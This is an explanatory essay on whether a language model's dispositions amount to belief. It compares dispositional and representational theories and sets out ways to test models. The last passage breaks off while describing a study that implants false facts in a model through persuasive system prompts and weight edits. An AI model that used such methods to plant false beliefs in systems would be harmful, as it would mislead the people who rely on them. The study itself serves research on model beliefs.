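# Do a Neural Network's Dispositions Amount to Belief? Dispositional Theories of Belief and the Case for Representation

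## What is in dispute: belief, dispositions and network weights

A dispositional theory of belief holds that to believe something is to have a certain pattern of tendencies: to say it when asked, rely on it when acting, draw conclusions from it, and feel surprise if it turns out false. The main rival theory, representationalism, holds that believing something requires an internal state that stands for what one believes and drives thought and behaviour in the right way. Philosophers developed both theories with human beings in mind, but the dispute now extends to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If the dispositional theory is right, whether such a network believes that Paris is the capital of France need not depend on whether that fact is somehow inside it, though people who ask the question usually expect it to.

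### Belief as an attitude to a proposition

Philosophers use "believe" more widely than people do in everyday English, where "I believe" often signals doubt or religious faith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines belief as taking something to be the case, whether or not one is thinking about it at the time. Most beliefs in this sense are mundane, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk.

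What a person believes is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Belief is one of several attitudes that people can take to a proposition. One person may believe that it will rain, while another doubts it and a third hopes it will. Unlike a hope or desire, a belief is mistaken if its proposition is false. Someone who believes that it is raining when it is dry has made a mistake, but someone who only wants rain has not.

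A question about what a network believes has to name a proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France, or that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. People often write the first, but hardly anyone has had reason to write the second, though anyone who remembers the order of the elements can work it out. A model that gets both right may therefore do so in a different way for each.

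Philosophers distinguish an occurrent belief, which a person has in mind now, from a standing belief, which a person keeps while asleep or busy with something else. Many of them call standing beliefs "dispositional", but using that label does not commit anyone to a dispositional theory. A representationalist can say that a standing belief is a stored representation, and that the belief becomes occurrent when the mind retrieves the representation.

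### Weights, activations and text

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a numerical weight. As Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function to it and passes the result to the next layer. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary, it computes the probability that this token comes next, given the ones before it: P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). To write a sentence, the program picks a probable token, adds it to the text, runs the longer text through the network and repeats.

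Training sets the weights. The network predicts the next token of some existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this, often over trillions of words of text. The result, a base model, continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. A later stage, post-training, adjusts the weights further using example conversations and human rankings of the model's replies.

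Weights differ from activations, the temporary numbers that a network computes while it processes one input. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next unless somebody trains the model again. The activations depend on the input and change with every new token. Give a model the words "The capital of France is", and activations spread through layer after layer until the last one yields a high probability for "Paris". No engineer typed in an entry for France. Whatever the network retains about France between conversations, it retains in its weights. (A chatbot may also receive the fact in its input, for instance from a web search, and then the weights need not supply it.)

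If a neural network has beliefs, a fair first guess is to look for standing beliefs in its weights and occurrent beliefs in its activations, but whether it has any beliefs is the question in dispute.

### Dispositions and what lies under them

A disposition is a tendency to enter a certain state under a certain condition. Salt, for example, is disposed to dissolve in water. Contact with water is the trigger (philosophers also say "stimulus condition"), and dissolving is the manifestation. Salt is soluble even while it is dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the simplest analysis, accepted by Gilbert Ryle among others, on which an object has the disposition to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about.

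That analysis needs repair, for reasons that bear on any test of a network. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material will not break when struck, yet most philosophers still count it as fragile, because the packing only blocks the process that leads from blow to breakage. Conversely, a dish can break whenever someone strikes it without being fragile. In an example from David Lewis, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. A model whose operator has forbidden it to discuss France resembles the packed glass, and a model that copies "Paris" from a search result looks a little like the dish.

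Things have their dispositions because of how they are made. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, calls the properties of a glass that are causally responsible for its shattering the causal basis of its fragility. The more common term, categorical basis, also fits the contrast with dispositions best. The categorical basis of salt's solubility is its structure as a crystal of charged particles that water molecules can pull apart. Different bases can support the same disposition; a china cup and a house of cards, for example, are both fragile. The basis also doesn't have to resemble the manifestation. A dry salt crystal, for example, looks nothing like brine.

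For the network, the trigger is a question about the French capital and the manifestation is the answer "Paris". The categorical basis is the set of weights and the architecture, which fixes how the units connect. Two models from separate training runs can share the disposition even though almost none of their weights match. Representationalists accept all of this, and so do sceptics who think all talk of machine belief is confused. They disagree about how to describe the basis, and about whether its description matters to belief.

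### What a representation is

Engineers often call any activation pattern that correlates with some feature of the input a "representation". Philosophers use the word more strictly, to mean at minimum an internal state that has content, can be true or false of something, and is useful to the system because of that content. On Millière and Buckner's account, the state must carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information, so that altering the state changes behaviour in a way that makes sense given the content. They add the constraint that the state must be capable of error.

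The last requirement is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose flies trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, and occasionally a bee does too. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. The usual solution appeals to the state's function. The state represents flies because evolution selected it for catching them, so it is wrong when a bee triggers it. In a language model, training would have to give states their functions, as evolution does in the frog.

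Representations in this sense can be very simple. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's field. In the northern hemisphere the magnets steer them downwards, away from oxygen-rich surface water that would poison them. The philosopher Fred Dretske counted such a magnet as representing the direction of safe water, but he did not count the bacterium as a believer, because it lacks a large, integrated set of such states acquired through learning. So finding a representation in a network does not by itself establish belief, and the representation's content also matters. Experiments on language models suggest that some of their states represent, in this minimal sense, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A belief about Paris would need a whole proposition as its content, one that says something about Paris and could be false.

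### The dichotomy, and the proposal that it may not matter

The question is usually put as whether a model's weights represent, for example, that Paris is the capital of France, or only dispose the model to say so. On the usual understanding, the model would be a candidate for belief in the first case and only a device that produces the right words in the second.

A system can have a disposition without a corresponding representation, as an older example from Daniel Dennett shows. He described a chess program that nearly always tries to bring its queen out early. This habit results from the combined effect of many specific strategies its programmers gave it. The program contains no statement that the queen should come out early, and nothing from which that statement quickly follows. A network's answer about Paris could conceivably work the same way.

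Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that a model only predicts tokens because developers trained it to predict tokens. A training objective does not describe everything the trained model learned to do. Saying that a model "is only disposed to say so" can be a similar error, because it treats a narrow disposition to print one word as if it were every disposition the model has. The interesting case is a model with many dispositions to do with Paris, which answers in several languages, corrects people who get the fact wrong and relies on it when planning a journey.

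The proposal under examination is that such a range of dispositions may be enough for belief. Its best-known living defender is Schwitzgebel, whose account in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2026) counts dispositions to think and feel as well as to act. To illustrate the idea behind the proposal, consider Rudolfo, an imagined character in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on belief, who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even though nobody has examined what is inside his head. It is less clear whether the same holds for a chatbot. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that the ordinary practice of ascribing beliefs gives some support for ascribing them to language models, though contrary evidence could defeat that support. It urges more caution about consciousness.

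Dispositionalism is the view that dispositions suffice for belief. People often confuse this with the claim that the network contains no representations, but dispositionalism takes no position on what the network contains. A dispositionalist can accept a detailed catalogue of the facts represented in a model's weights and regard it as the explanation of the model's dispositions, much as crystal structure explains solubility without being what "soluble" means. Schwitzgebel's blog post *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016) gives a reason for leaving the question open, which is that it is too early to say whether the workings of connectionist networks (networks of weighted connections, like these models) amount to language-like representations, map-like ones or neither.

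| What the network has | If dispositions suffice | If belief requires a representation |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern of dispositions and a matching representation | It believes | It believes, provided the representation plays the right role |
| The pattern without the representation | It believes | It does not believe |
| The representation without the pattern | It does not believe | It may believe, if something else blocks the pattern |

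For a dispositionalist, a system believes something if it has the right pattern of dispositions. Finding representations inside a model therefore does not refute dispositionalism, and failing to find them does not show that the dispositionalist should withdraw the word "belief". Dispositionalism and representationalism disagree only about systems that have the pattern or the representation without the other. A representationalist could remove even that disagreement by saying that any system with the right pattern thereby stores the representation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on belief points out that this risks collapsing representationalism into dispositionalism. The distinction matters only if a network could have the right dispositions and still lack the representation.

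Whether machines could have beliefs long seemed to depend on which theory of belief one accepted. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) note in *Belief* that, in much of the classic literature, thermostats and chess computers counted as believers only on a strongly dispositional view. They add that language models challenge this assumption, because their internal representations may be complex enough to satisfy other theories too.

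### Ryle and Fodor

The dispositional side begins with Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle attacked the picture, which he blamed on Descartes, of the mind as a hidden inner theatre whose events cause what the body does. For Ryle, a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin is disposed to say so readily, object when others deny it, draw consequences from it, skate warily, shudder and picture accidents. The belief consists in nothing beyond these dispositions, and Ryle did not think the disposition causes the wary skating. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* notes that he is often mistaken for a strict behaviourist who reduces the mind to outward movements; the shuddering and picturing show why that is wrong. Schwitzgebel's early draft *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000) names Ryle as its inspiration.

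Jerry Fodor, the most influential representationalist, accepted the inner causes that Ryle distrusted. Everyday explanation treats beliefs as states that have contents and also make things happen, and Fodor wanted to know how one state could do both. His answer, in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and *Psychosemantics* (1987), was that a belief is a relation to a sentence in the head. More generally, an organism has an attitude to a proposition P if and only if it stands in a particular computational relation to a mental representation that means that P. To believe that Paris is the capital of France is to have an inner sentence with that meaning in the "belief box", a metaphor for whatever role distinguishes believing from wanting or supposing. The sentence is written in an inner code and has effects through its shape, as a string of symbols does in a computer. A mind holding "if it rains,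 it pours" and "it rains" can therefore move to "it pours" by a mechanical step that also preserves truth. On this view, a network that showed every outward sign of believing that Paris is the capital of France, but had no such inner sentence, would not believe it.

### The order of the questions

To judge whether a network believes that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, one must first specify which dispositions make up that belief, and then test the model for them. The right answers then need sorting, since each may show something the model already believed or something it worked out on the spot. The next step is to examine how the model handles related propositions, because an answer that never combines with anything else looks more like a reflex than a belief. Wrong answers need the same care, because a false belief, a slip and a lie can all produce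 the same words.

These steps establish which behaviour needs explaining, so they come before the search inside the network for a specific stored content that causes the answer. Fodor's followers will regard that search as decisive, while Ryle's could in principle do without it. If the behaviour and the inner workings support different conclusions, the judge has to decide which settles the question. Only after deciding that the model has a belief does it make sense to ask whether that belief is also true and justified, as the traditional analysis of knowledge requires.

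## Listing the dispositions that make up a belief

Testing whether a network believes that Paris is the capital of France requires knowing what having that belief involves. Schwitzgebel gave the most developed dispositional answer in 2002. On his view, people are apt to associate any given belief with a "dispositional stereotype", an open-ended cluster of dispositions characteristic of someone who holds it. To believe the proposition is to match that stereotype well enough. He models this on the stereotype of a tiger, which includes having four legs, though a three-legged tiger is still a tiger.

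### The profile for beer in the fridge

Schwitzgebel's example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Someone with this belief will say so if the subject comes up, go to the fridge when they want a beer, and offer one to a thirsty guest. These dispositions are behavioural, because they appear in speech or action. The same person may also say silently to themselves that there is beer in the fridge, and will feel surprised if they open the door and find none. Schwitzgebel calls these dispositions phenomenal, because they appear in conscious experience. He adds cognitive dispositions, which lead to further mental states that experience alone does not fully characterise, such as concluding that there is beer in the house or acquiring a new desire or habit that fits the belief. Some dispositions are mixtures, such as the disposition to search the fridge anxiously when the beer seems to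 have run out.

The list of dispositions that make up a belief has no natural end, and nobody has the whole list in mind. Schwitzgebel points out that people can associate dispositions with the belief that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard, even if they have never considered that belief. They can do the same for the belief that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. Someone who believes this will name cobalt when asked which element is there, expect its atomic number to be two higher than manganese's, and look twice at a wall chart that puts nickel in that square.

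Dispositions also differ in whether they are capacities or tendencies. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, follows Ryle in noting that someone can have a capacity without the matching tendency. A husband, for example, may be able to smooth over tensions in his marriage but seldom do it. Similarly, a model that names cobalt only after a prompt tells it to write out the elements in order has the capacity to name it. Whether it also has the tendency depends on what it does without the prompt, and a judge's notes should record the two separately.

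### Matching a profile well enough

No single disposition on the list is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Even a feeling of inner assent to a sentence is not sufficient, since people sometimes feel assent to sentences they do not understand. Whether someone has the belief depends on how much of the profile they have and how central those parts are. Printing the word "Paris" therefore cannot establish that a model has the belief, nor can one failure to print it establish that it lacks the belief.

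How close the match must be depends on why someone is asking. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a child studying for a test reads that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, and remembers it. She is unsure whether Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or American natives, so she will not conclude that Europeans landed there in 1620. It seems fine to say that she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620 if the conversation is about how she will score on a quiz of dates, but in other conversations it does not. Her state of mind is the same in each conversation, but the most useful short description of it changes.

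Sometimes no short description fits a person's dispositions. Ellen, another of Schwitzgebel's examples, studied Spanish for four years and readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man. If that word came to mind she would withdraw the generalisation, but usually it does not. Schwitzgebel concludes that she is in between believing and not believing it. This is different from having low confidence, since she is quite sure of the rule whenever someone asks. Someone could know every one of her dispositions and still be unable to say yes or no, and in Schwitzgebel's view there would be nothing left to find out.

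An in-between verdict still has to be informative. It should set out where the subject matches the profile and where they depart from it, say whether the departures follow a familiar pattern, and indicate which dispositions matter for the purpose at hand. One familiar pattern is the person who agrees when somebody else mentions a former classmate's surname but cannot produce it unaided. A model could show the same pattern with cobalt, confirming the position when a user states it and failing to name the element when a user asks. (Schwitzgebel also draws on in-between cases for an argument against stored representations, which is a separate matter.)

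Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. To be extraverted is to enjoy parties, talk readily, take the lead in company and so on, and nobody thinks a person could have this whole pattern and still lack extraversion. Extraverts' brains produce the pattern, but a person with a different sort of brain that produced it would be just as extraverted. He thinks beliefs work the same way, and he calls such theories superficial. *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* defines superficialism about a property as the view that readily observed facts, as opposed to deeper ones, entirely determine whether a thing has the property. For belief, Schwitzgebel counts behaviour, conscious experience and the cognitive states that connect them as surface facts, and neural states and low-level architecture as deeper ones. A network's weights and activations are also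 deeper facts, and a superficialist consults them only for evidence of dispositions that are hard to trigger.

### Joe, who hides his beer

Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, but he is stingy. When a guest asks for a beer, he doesn't offer one and may even deny having any. He still believes the beer is there. The dispositions in a profile hold only other things being equal, that is, under certain unstated conditions. Joe will agree that there is beer in the fridge if he hears the question, understands the language, is able to speak, and has not decided to lie.

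When one of these conditions fails, Joe has an excuse, and his failure to speak does not count at all against his having the belief. Similarly, packing material can keep a glass from breaking, but the glass is still fragile. Some excuses are only partial. If Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but does not think Budweiser is a type of beer, it is unclear whether he believes there is beer in his fridge.

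Schwitzgebel considers a rule for separating excused failures from real departures. In the clear cases of excuse, the failure comes without other departures. Joe still thinks silently about his beer, and once the guest leaves he behaves as any owner of beer would. But if he denied having any beer, and nobody could trace the denial to an outside cause, a wish to deceive or a misheard question, one would expect other departures too and would conclude that he does not realise the beer is there.

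Schwitzgebel declines to make containment a rule because it would add nothing. A generalisation that holds "other things being equal" already allows for exceptions that leave it basically intact, so a rule excusing exactly those exceptions only repeats the point. We still have to judge how wide a range of circumstances the failure is likely to cover and how much failure in those circumstances matters. He thinks practised familiarity with a subject guides both judgements better than explicit rules can, in science as much as in everyday life. Geologists, for example, rely on the generalisation that rivers wear away the outer bank at a bend without listing every condition under which it fails, such as when the river is frozen.

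Containment can serve as evidence even if it is no use as a definition, because it yields predictions that may turn out false. If an operator's instruction is all that keeps a model from saying that Paris is the capital of France, lifting the instruction should bring back the whole profile. If a judge blames a wrong answer about cobalt on the odd wording of the question, the model should answer correctly when the question is worded normally, and it should have no trouble with related questions. If the errors persist, the odd wording does not explain them. These checks help answer the worry that a judge without a rule can excuse anything, which would be a serious weakness with networks because their admirers can easily find excuses for them.

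### The circularity objection

Joe's behaviour depends on his stinginess as well as on his belief about the fridge. In 1957 Roderick Chisholm turned this into a general objection. Suppose Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the railway terminal in twenty-five minutes. He is disposed to go to the terminal only if he wants to pick her up and has roughly correct beliefs about the way there. Anyone who defines his belief by what it disposes him to do must therefore mention a desire and some other beliefs. Defining the desire raises the same difficulty, since what a desire makes someone do depends on what they believe. Peter Geach made a similar point the same year, and together they persuaded many philosophers that nobody could translate statements about belief into statements about behaviour.

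Schwitzgebel grants the point but replies that he never tried to translate talk of belief into other terms. He wants to say when a person believes a particular proposition, and he sees nothing wrong with mentioning the person's other beliefs to do so. The circularity would be a problem only for someone trying to eliminate the word "belief" altogether.

This reply seems fair for human beings but less convincing for a network. A judge might reason that the model output "Paris" because it believes Paris is the capital and wants to answer truthfully. But that assumes the model has a desire in order to show that it has a belief, when the question was whether it has either.

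A second reply, which does not rely on such assumptions, goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. David Lewis applied Ramsey's method to mental terms in 1972. The idea is to define them all at once. Take a toy theory with three claims. Seeing rain tends to produce the belief that it is raining, a warning about wet clothes tends to produce the desire to stay dry, and the belief and the desire together tend to make a person take an umbrella. Now replace the mental terms with variables:

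There are states B and D such that rain in front of a person's eyes tends to put them in B, a warning about wet clothes tends to put them in D, and being in both tends to make them take an umbrella.

No word for belief or desire is left, yet the sentence fixes what B and D are by their relations to each other and to things anyone can observe. In general, a theory T with mental terms m₁, …, mₙ and observational terms o₁, …, oₖ gives way to

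∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T(x₁, …, xₙ; o₁, …, oₖ),

and to have the belief that m₁ named is to be in the state that fills the place of x₁. Plenty of things could fill the places in a theory with three claims. Lewis meant the method for the whole body of everyday psychology, which has so many connections that very little could fill all of them.

Schwitzgebel applies the method to cognitive dispositions. He suggests that one could in principle eliminate all the terms for these dispositions together, leaving a network anchored only by behaviour and experience. Lewis expected science to find real inner states that fill the variables, in our case brain states, whereas Schwitzgebel treats the variables as placeholders. A representationalist who accepts the formula can therefore still ask what B is, and will hope it is a representation.

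### Moore and Botterill's case against profiles

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that Chisholm's point is a more serious problem than Schwitzgebel admits. They call it the argument from interactive function. Most people who think a cup contains hemlock will not drink from it, but Socrates believed it and drank. A belief's effects depend on how it interacts with everything else in the mind, and in their view no dispositional profile qualified by "other things being equal" can accommodate that.

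Moore and Botterill argue mainly from a survey of how beliefs connect with desires. The belief that it is raining has something like a profile because it is customarily connected with the common desire to keep dry, and the standard examples are all beliefs of this sort. Even the belief about beer is one of them only because of shared customs, since someone in a household that abhors alcohol might find the beer and throw it out. The belief that it is 6.30 a.m. leads one person to leap out of bed and another to stay there, and any list of what it disposes people to do soon becomes hopelessly long. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena hardly connects with anyone's desires. They argue that a dispositionalist can say at best that people who believe it will say so if they want to be informative, which amounts to a quiz-game theory of belief. Moore and Botterill conclude that beliefs are stored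 information, which other states use in countless ways, and that dispositions are some of its effects. Defining a belief by its dispositions seems to them like defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes on various means of transport. They also explain in-between cases in representationalist terms, as failures to access stored information or as conflicts between beliefs.

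The objection is weakest in the Napoleon example, where Moore and Botterill count connections with desires and the disposition to assert but leave out the inferences and feelings that are supposed to distinguish Schwitzgebel's account from older ones. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena would be startled by a plaque marking his deathbed on Elba, would correct a student's essay that said otherwise, and would conclude that he never returned to Paris alive. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that for narrow beliefs most of the pattern concerns what a person would do in situations that never arise, but he still considers the pattern vast.

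Their argument about personality traits is stronger. A hot-tempered person tends towards anger whatever else is true of them, while the belief that it is 6.30 a.m. does not incline anyone towards anything in particular. Schwitzgebel in effect concedes much of this with a later example. A woman who finds plaid dungarees hideous might wear a pair to repel a suitor, and he counts her disposition to do so as part of what her belief consists in. A profile that includes such dispositions covers what would make sense for someone with that belief given any set of aims and other beliefs, rather than typical behaviour. The only way to write it out is therefore to start from the proposition and ask what follows from it.

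Moore and Botterill could say that this proves their point, because the information accounts for the whole pattern. But it shows only that the person who ascribes the belief needs the proposition to describe the pattern. It does not show that the proposition is stored inside the believer, any more than describing a parcel as weighing three kilograms shows that there is a number inside the parcel. Their comparison with distance also falls short. Distance differs from travel time because a tape measure can measure it independently, but representationalists and dispositionalists disagree about whether belief has any such independent measure. The argument therefore does not refute the dispositional account, but it changes how a judge should write the list. Each entry has to name the aims and background information under which the system would do or conclude a certain thing, and for propositions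 like the one about cobalt, most entries will be inferences.

### Whether experience belongs on the list

A person who believes that Paris is the capital of France would feel surprised to read that the government had always sat in Lyon. Nobody has established that a language model feels anything, so anyone judging whether a model has this belief must decide whether the list of relevant dispositions should include phenomenal ones, meaning dispositions to have certain experiences.

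Many dispositionalists define belief only by dispositions to act. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) calls these accounts narrow, in contrast to wide accounts like Schwitzgebel's, which include other dispositions too. Its leading examples of narrow accounts are Robert Stalnaker's and Ruth Barcan Marcus's. On Stalnaker's account, people believe P if they are disposed to act in ways that would generally satisfy their desires if P and their other beliefs were true. They desire P if they are disposed to act in ways that would generally bring P about if their beliefs were true. Marcus holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were so, given one's desires, needs and external circumstances.

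Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these definitions to language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with written files of memories and goals. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited residents and asked what activities they would like. It acted as if it wanted a party to happen and knew its surroundings fairly well, so on a narrow account the agent has beliefs. Schwitzgebel notes that a model that only produces text is a harder case, because some narrow accounts might require bodily action in the world we share, while others might accept linguistic behaviour.

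Schwitzgebel keeps the phenomenal dispositions. He concludes that an entity with no conscious experience could at best be an in-between believer, since it would match one important part of the profile and depart sharply from another. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that, as far as they know, he gives no argument that his account works better than a narrower one that includes cognitive dispositions but not phenomenal ones. The objection has some force against the 2002 paper. That paper uses phenomenal dispositions to deal with imaginary creatures such as Galen Strawson's "weather watchers", who have opinions about the weather but cannot act on them, and their cognitive dispositions might have worked as well.

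The superficialism paper does give a practical argument. People ascribe beliefs to track what others inwardly think and feel as well as what they will do. A friend's opinion of your new boyfriend's dungarees matters even if she never voices it. Schwitzgebel adds that ascribing a belief would seem badly wrong if someone said one thing while inwardly thinking the opposite. But a narrow account can account for that case too, since a person who inwardly thinks the opposite will draw different conclusions and make different plans. The practical argument is most persuasive about feelings that affect nothing else, but people's intuitions about those feelings are the least settled. Schwitzgebel reports that intuitions probably diverge over a being that behaves exactly like a believer and experiences nothing. He has no strong objection to defending a purely behavioural version on practical grounds.

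A judge could also set aside the phenomenal part of the profile, just as people set aside the part that involves talking when they say a dog believes there is a bone by the tree. Schwitzgebel observes that this doesn't mislead anyone, because nobody thinks dogs talk. The same shortcut is riskier with language models, because people disagree about whether they are conscious, and someone who hears that a model "believes" something may take it to have an inner life. Schwitzgebel therefore proposes a separate word, belief* (with an asterisk), which drops every requirement of conscious experience. A system has a belief* if it has the right behavioural dispositions, together with cognitive dispositions that one can characterise through networks of behavioural ones. For example, if a nursing robot rolls to the drawer where it left the pills yesterday, after somebody has moved them, it behaves as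 if it had a false belief* about where they are. Schwitzgebel expects that people will eventually drop the asterisk when they speak.

### The five conditions of belief*

For language models, Schwitzgebel offers five conditions, which he says others could refine or extend. The table lists each one with what it would require of a model in the two running examples.

| Condition for a belief* that P | Paris is the capital of France | Cobalt is two places to the right of manganese |
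|---|---|---|
| The model consistently outputs P, or text to the same effect, when someone asks about P directly | It answers "Paris" however the user words the question | It names cobalt when a user asks what stands there |
| It frequently outputs P when P is relevant to something else it is writing | It mentions that Paris is the capital when explaining why most embassies in France are there | It mentions the two places when explaining why a cobalt atom has two more protons |
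| It rarely denies P, professes ignorance of P, or denies what plainly follows from P and its other beliefs* | It does not name Lyon, or place the French capital on the Mediterranean | It does not name iron, or describe cobalt and manganese as neighbours |
| When P and its other beliefs* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to the text ahead, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes Q easier to output later | It sends a traveller who wants to see every EU capital to Paris | Given that iron comes straight after manganese, it places iron straight before cobalt |
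| These dispositions stay fairly stable unless new evidence against P comes in | It keeps its answer when the user merely sounds doubtful | It gives the same answer in the next conversation |

Two of the conditions mention the model's other beliefs*, so Chisholm's circularity problem returns. Schwitzgebel's first reply, that his account may refer to the subject's other beliefs, is of little use when the judge doubts that the model has any. That leaves the joint definition of Ramsey and Lewis, which can be tied only to behaviour now that experience has been left out. The inner state in the fourth condition is one of that definition's placeholders. It is the right state because it makes certain text more likely later on, so a judge can establish that a model meets the condition without reading its activations. The conditions also don't require the model to have stored the fact in advance. A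 model that reliably works out cobalt's position afresh each time could meet all five.

Words like "consistently" and "rarely" set no threshold. Schwitzgebel considers this vagueness an advantage, since concepts of personality are vague in the same way, and he recommends ascribing a belief* when the dispositions match well enough for the purpose. He also warns against too strict a standard, since human believers are inconsistent too.

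In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that the language models of that time did not generally meet the conditions, because they made things up, reversed themselves and drew tangled inferences. ChatGPT 4.5, for example, sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes eggs to waffles. On 11 March he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese. It answered iron, then said that the element must have atomic number 27 and that this was iron. Next it listed manganese as 25, iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. The reply fits some of the profile because it includes the right answer and the right atomic numbers, but it also contradicts both, which violates the third condition. Schwitzgebel thought it probably wrong to credit the model with a belief* about cobalt. He was much readier to credit models with a belief* about Paris, because he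 found them stable on widely shared facts and good at drawing further conclusions from what they had said.

Those verdicts are about the models of early 2025. The conditions apply to any later model, but a judge has to ask that model the questions too. One awkward reply about cobalt is weak evidence of a disposition, even in the model that gave it.

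## Testing a language model for those dispositions

The program that generates a language model's replies usually picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the network computes, so the same question can produce "cobalt" in one conversation and "iron" in the next. Testing for a disposition therefore takes many replies, gathered under different conditions. Testers first have to decide which entity those replies are evidence about.

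### Weights, conversation or character

At least three things could be the believer. The first is the weights, which are the same in every conversation. The second is a single conversation, which combines the weights with all the text so far, and that text can change what the model writes next. The third is a character, a persona that the model keeps up because of a prompt or because post-training has made it the default, as with the helpful assistant that most users meet.

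Suppose a user is writing a novel in which the French government has moved to Lyon. The model spends an hour helping her, plans the hero's train journey to the ministries in Lyon, and corrects her when she forgets the move. Its behavior in that conversation matches much of the profile for believing that Lyon is the capital, while its behavior in other conversations, with the same weights, matches the profile for believing that Paris is.

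Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to a virtual entity bound to the conversation's memory thread, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. He attributes quasi-beliefs to this entity. A system has a quasi-belief that P if its behaviour is interpretable, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes P. Interpretivists hold that being interpretable in this way is all there is to believing. Chalmers borrows their definition only to fix the meaning of "quasi-belief", and leaves open whether language models really believe anything. Quasi-belief plays much the same role as Schwitzgebel's belief*, but Schwitzgebel lists conditions to check.

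Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, worries that terms like "quasi-desire" apply too easily. One could say that Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot ELIZA quasi-desired to know more about its users, because it kept turning their remarks into questions. To Congdon, ELIZA and a language model seem to differ in more than degree, and he thinks philosophers will eventually have to say whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual one. Testing addresses part of this worry, because ELIZA looks curious only while people chat to it about themselves, and on any other task it does nothing that could be interpreted as a belief or desire. A dispositionalist will call that a very large difference of degree. Anyone who thinks the two systems differ in kind will have to appeal to consciousness or to how they work.

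Some people think that a language model only ever plays roles. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, points out that comparisons with role play usually presuppose an underlying agent, as an actor who plays Macbeth has his own opinions about Scotland. The computer scientist Wilder describes two ways of thinking about a model whose personas behave very differently. It may be a platform that simulates several agents, each with its own beliefs, or it may be one agent with beliefs beneath all the personas, in which case some of the inconsistencies count against it. A dispositionalist can treat this partly as an empirical question. If the model gives Paris as the capital of France in every persona except those set up to think otherwise, there is a good case for attributing the belief* to the weights. If the answer changed with each persona, only the personas could have the belief*.

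*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) measured how much a single conversation contributes to a model's opinion. The researchers gave two models cases with an uncertain answer, such as whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf. For each case, the model wrote several separate stretches of reasoning, and after each one the researchers asked it several times for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case was associated with which stretch of reasoning came before them. An opinion that a model reaches by reasoning therefore depends partly on the conversation. The effect is probably smaller for a fact as familiar as the capital of France, but it could be large for cobalt if the model finds the answer only by writing out the elements.

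Each candidate needs its own test. To test the weights, a judge varies the conversation, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the persona, and looks for what stays the same. To test a conversation, the judge keeps its text fixed and has the model continue it many times, as Smolin and Wilder did. To test a character, the judge keeps the instructions that create it and changes everything else.

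### Varying the question and the task

The obvious way to start testing the weights is to ask the same question in many forms, such as a plain question, a Hindi translation, a crossword clue, and a multiple-choice item with Marseille listed first. For cobalt, the judge might ask for the name, ask for the symbol, or leave a blank square in a chart. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) cites a study in which Moore and colleagues (not the Moore of Moore and Botterill) reworded, translated and reformatted questions. They found models reasonably consistent on simple factual topics and less so on controversial ones.

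The correct answer to some of the questions should be "no". A model that tends to agree will confirm that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, but it may also say this of nickel, which is three places to the right. Its "yes" about cobalt is evidence only to the extent that it says "yes" less often about nickel.

Tasks that require the fact without asking for it are harder to pass by repeating a phrase. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, designed a set of them to find out how deeply a model believes facts that researchers have implanted in it. They used 24 false facts, which ranged from the conceivable, such as a golfer's decision in 2022 to turn down a rival tour, to the blatant, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They implanted each one in Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, in three ways:

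- a persuasive system prompt that presented the fact as true
- a surgical edit to the weights associated with the fact
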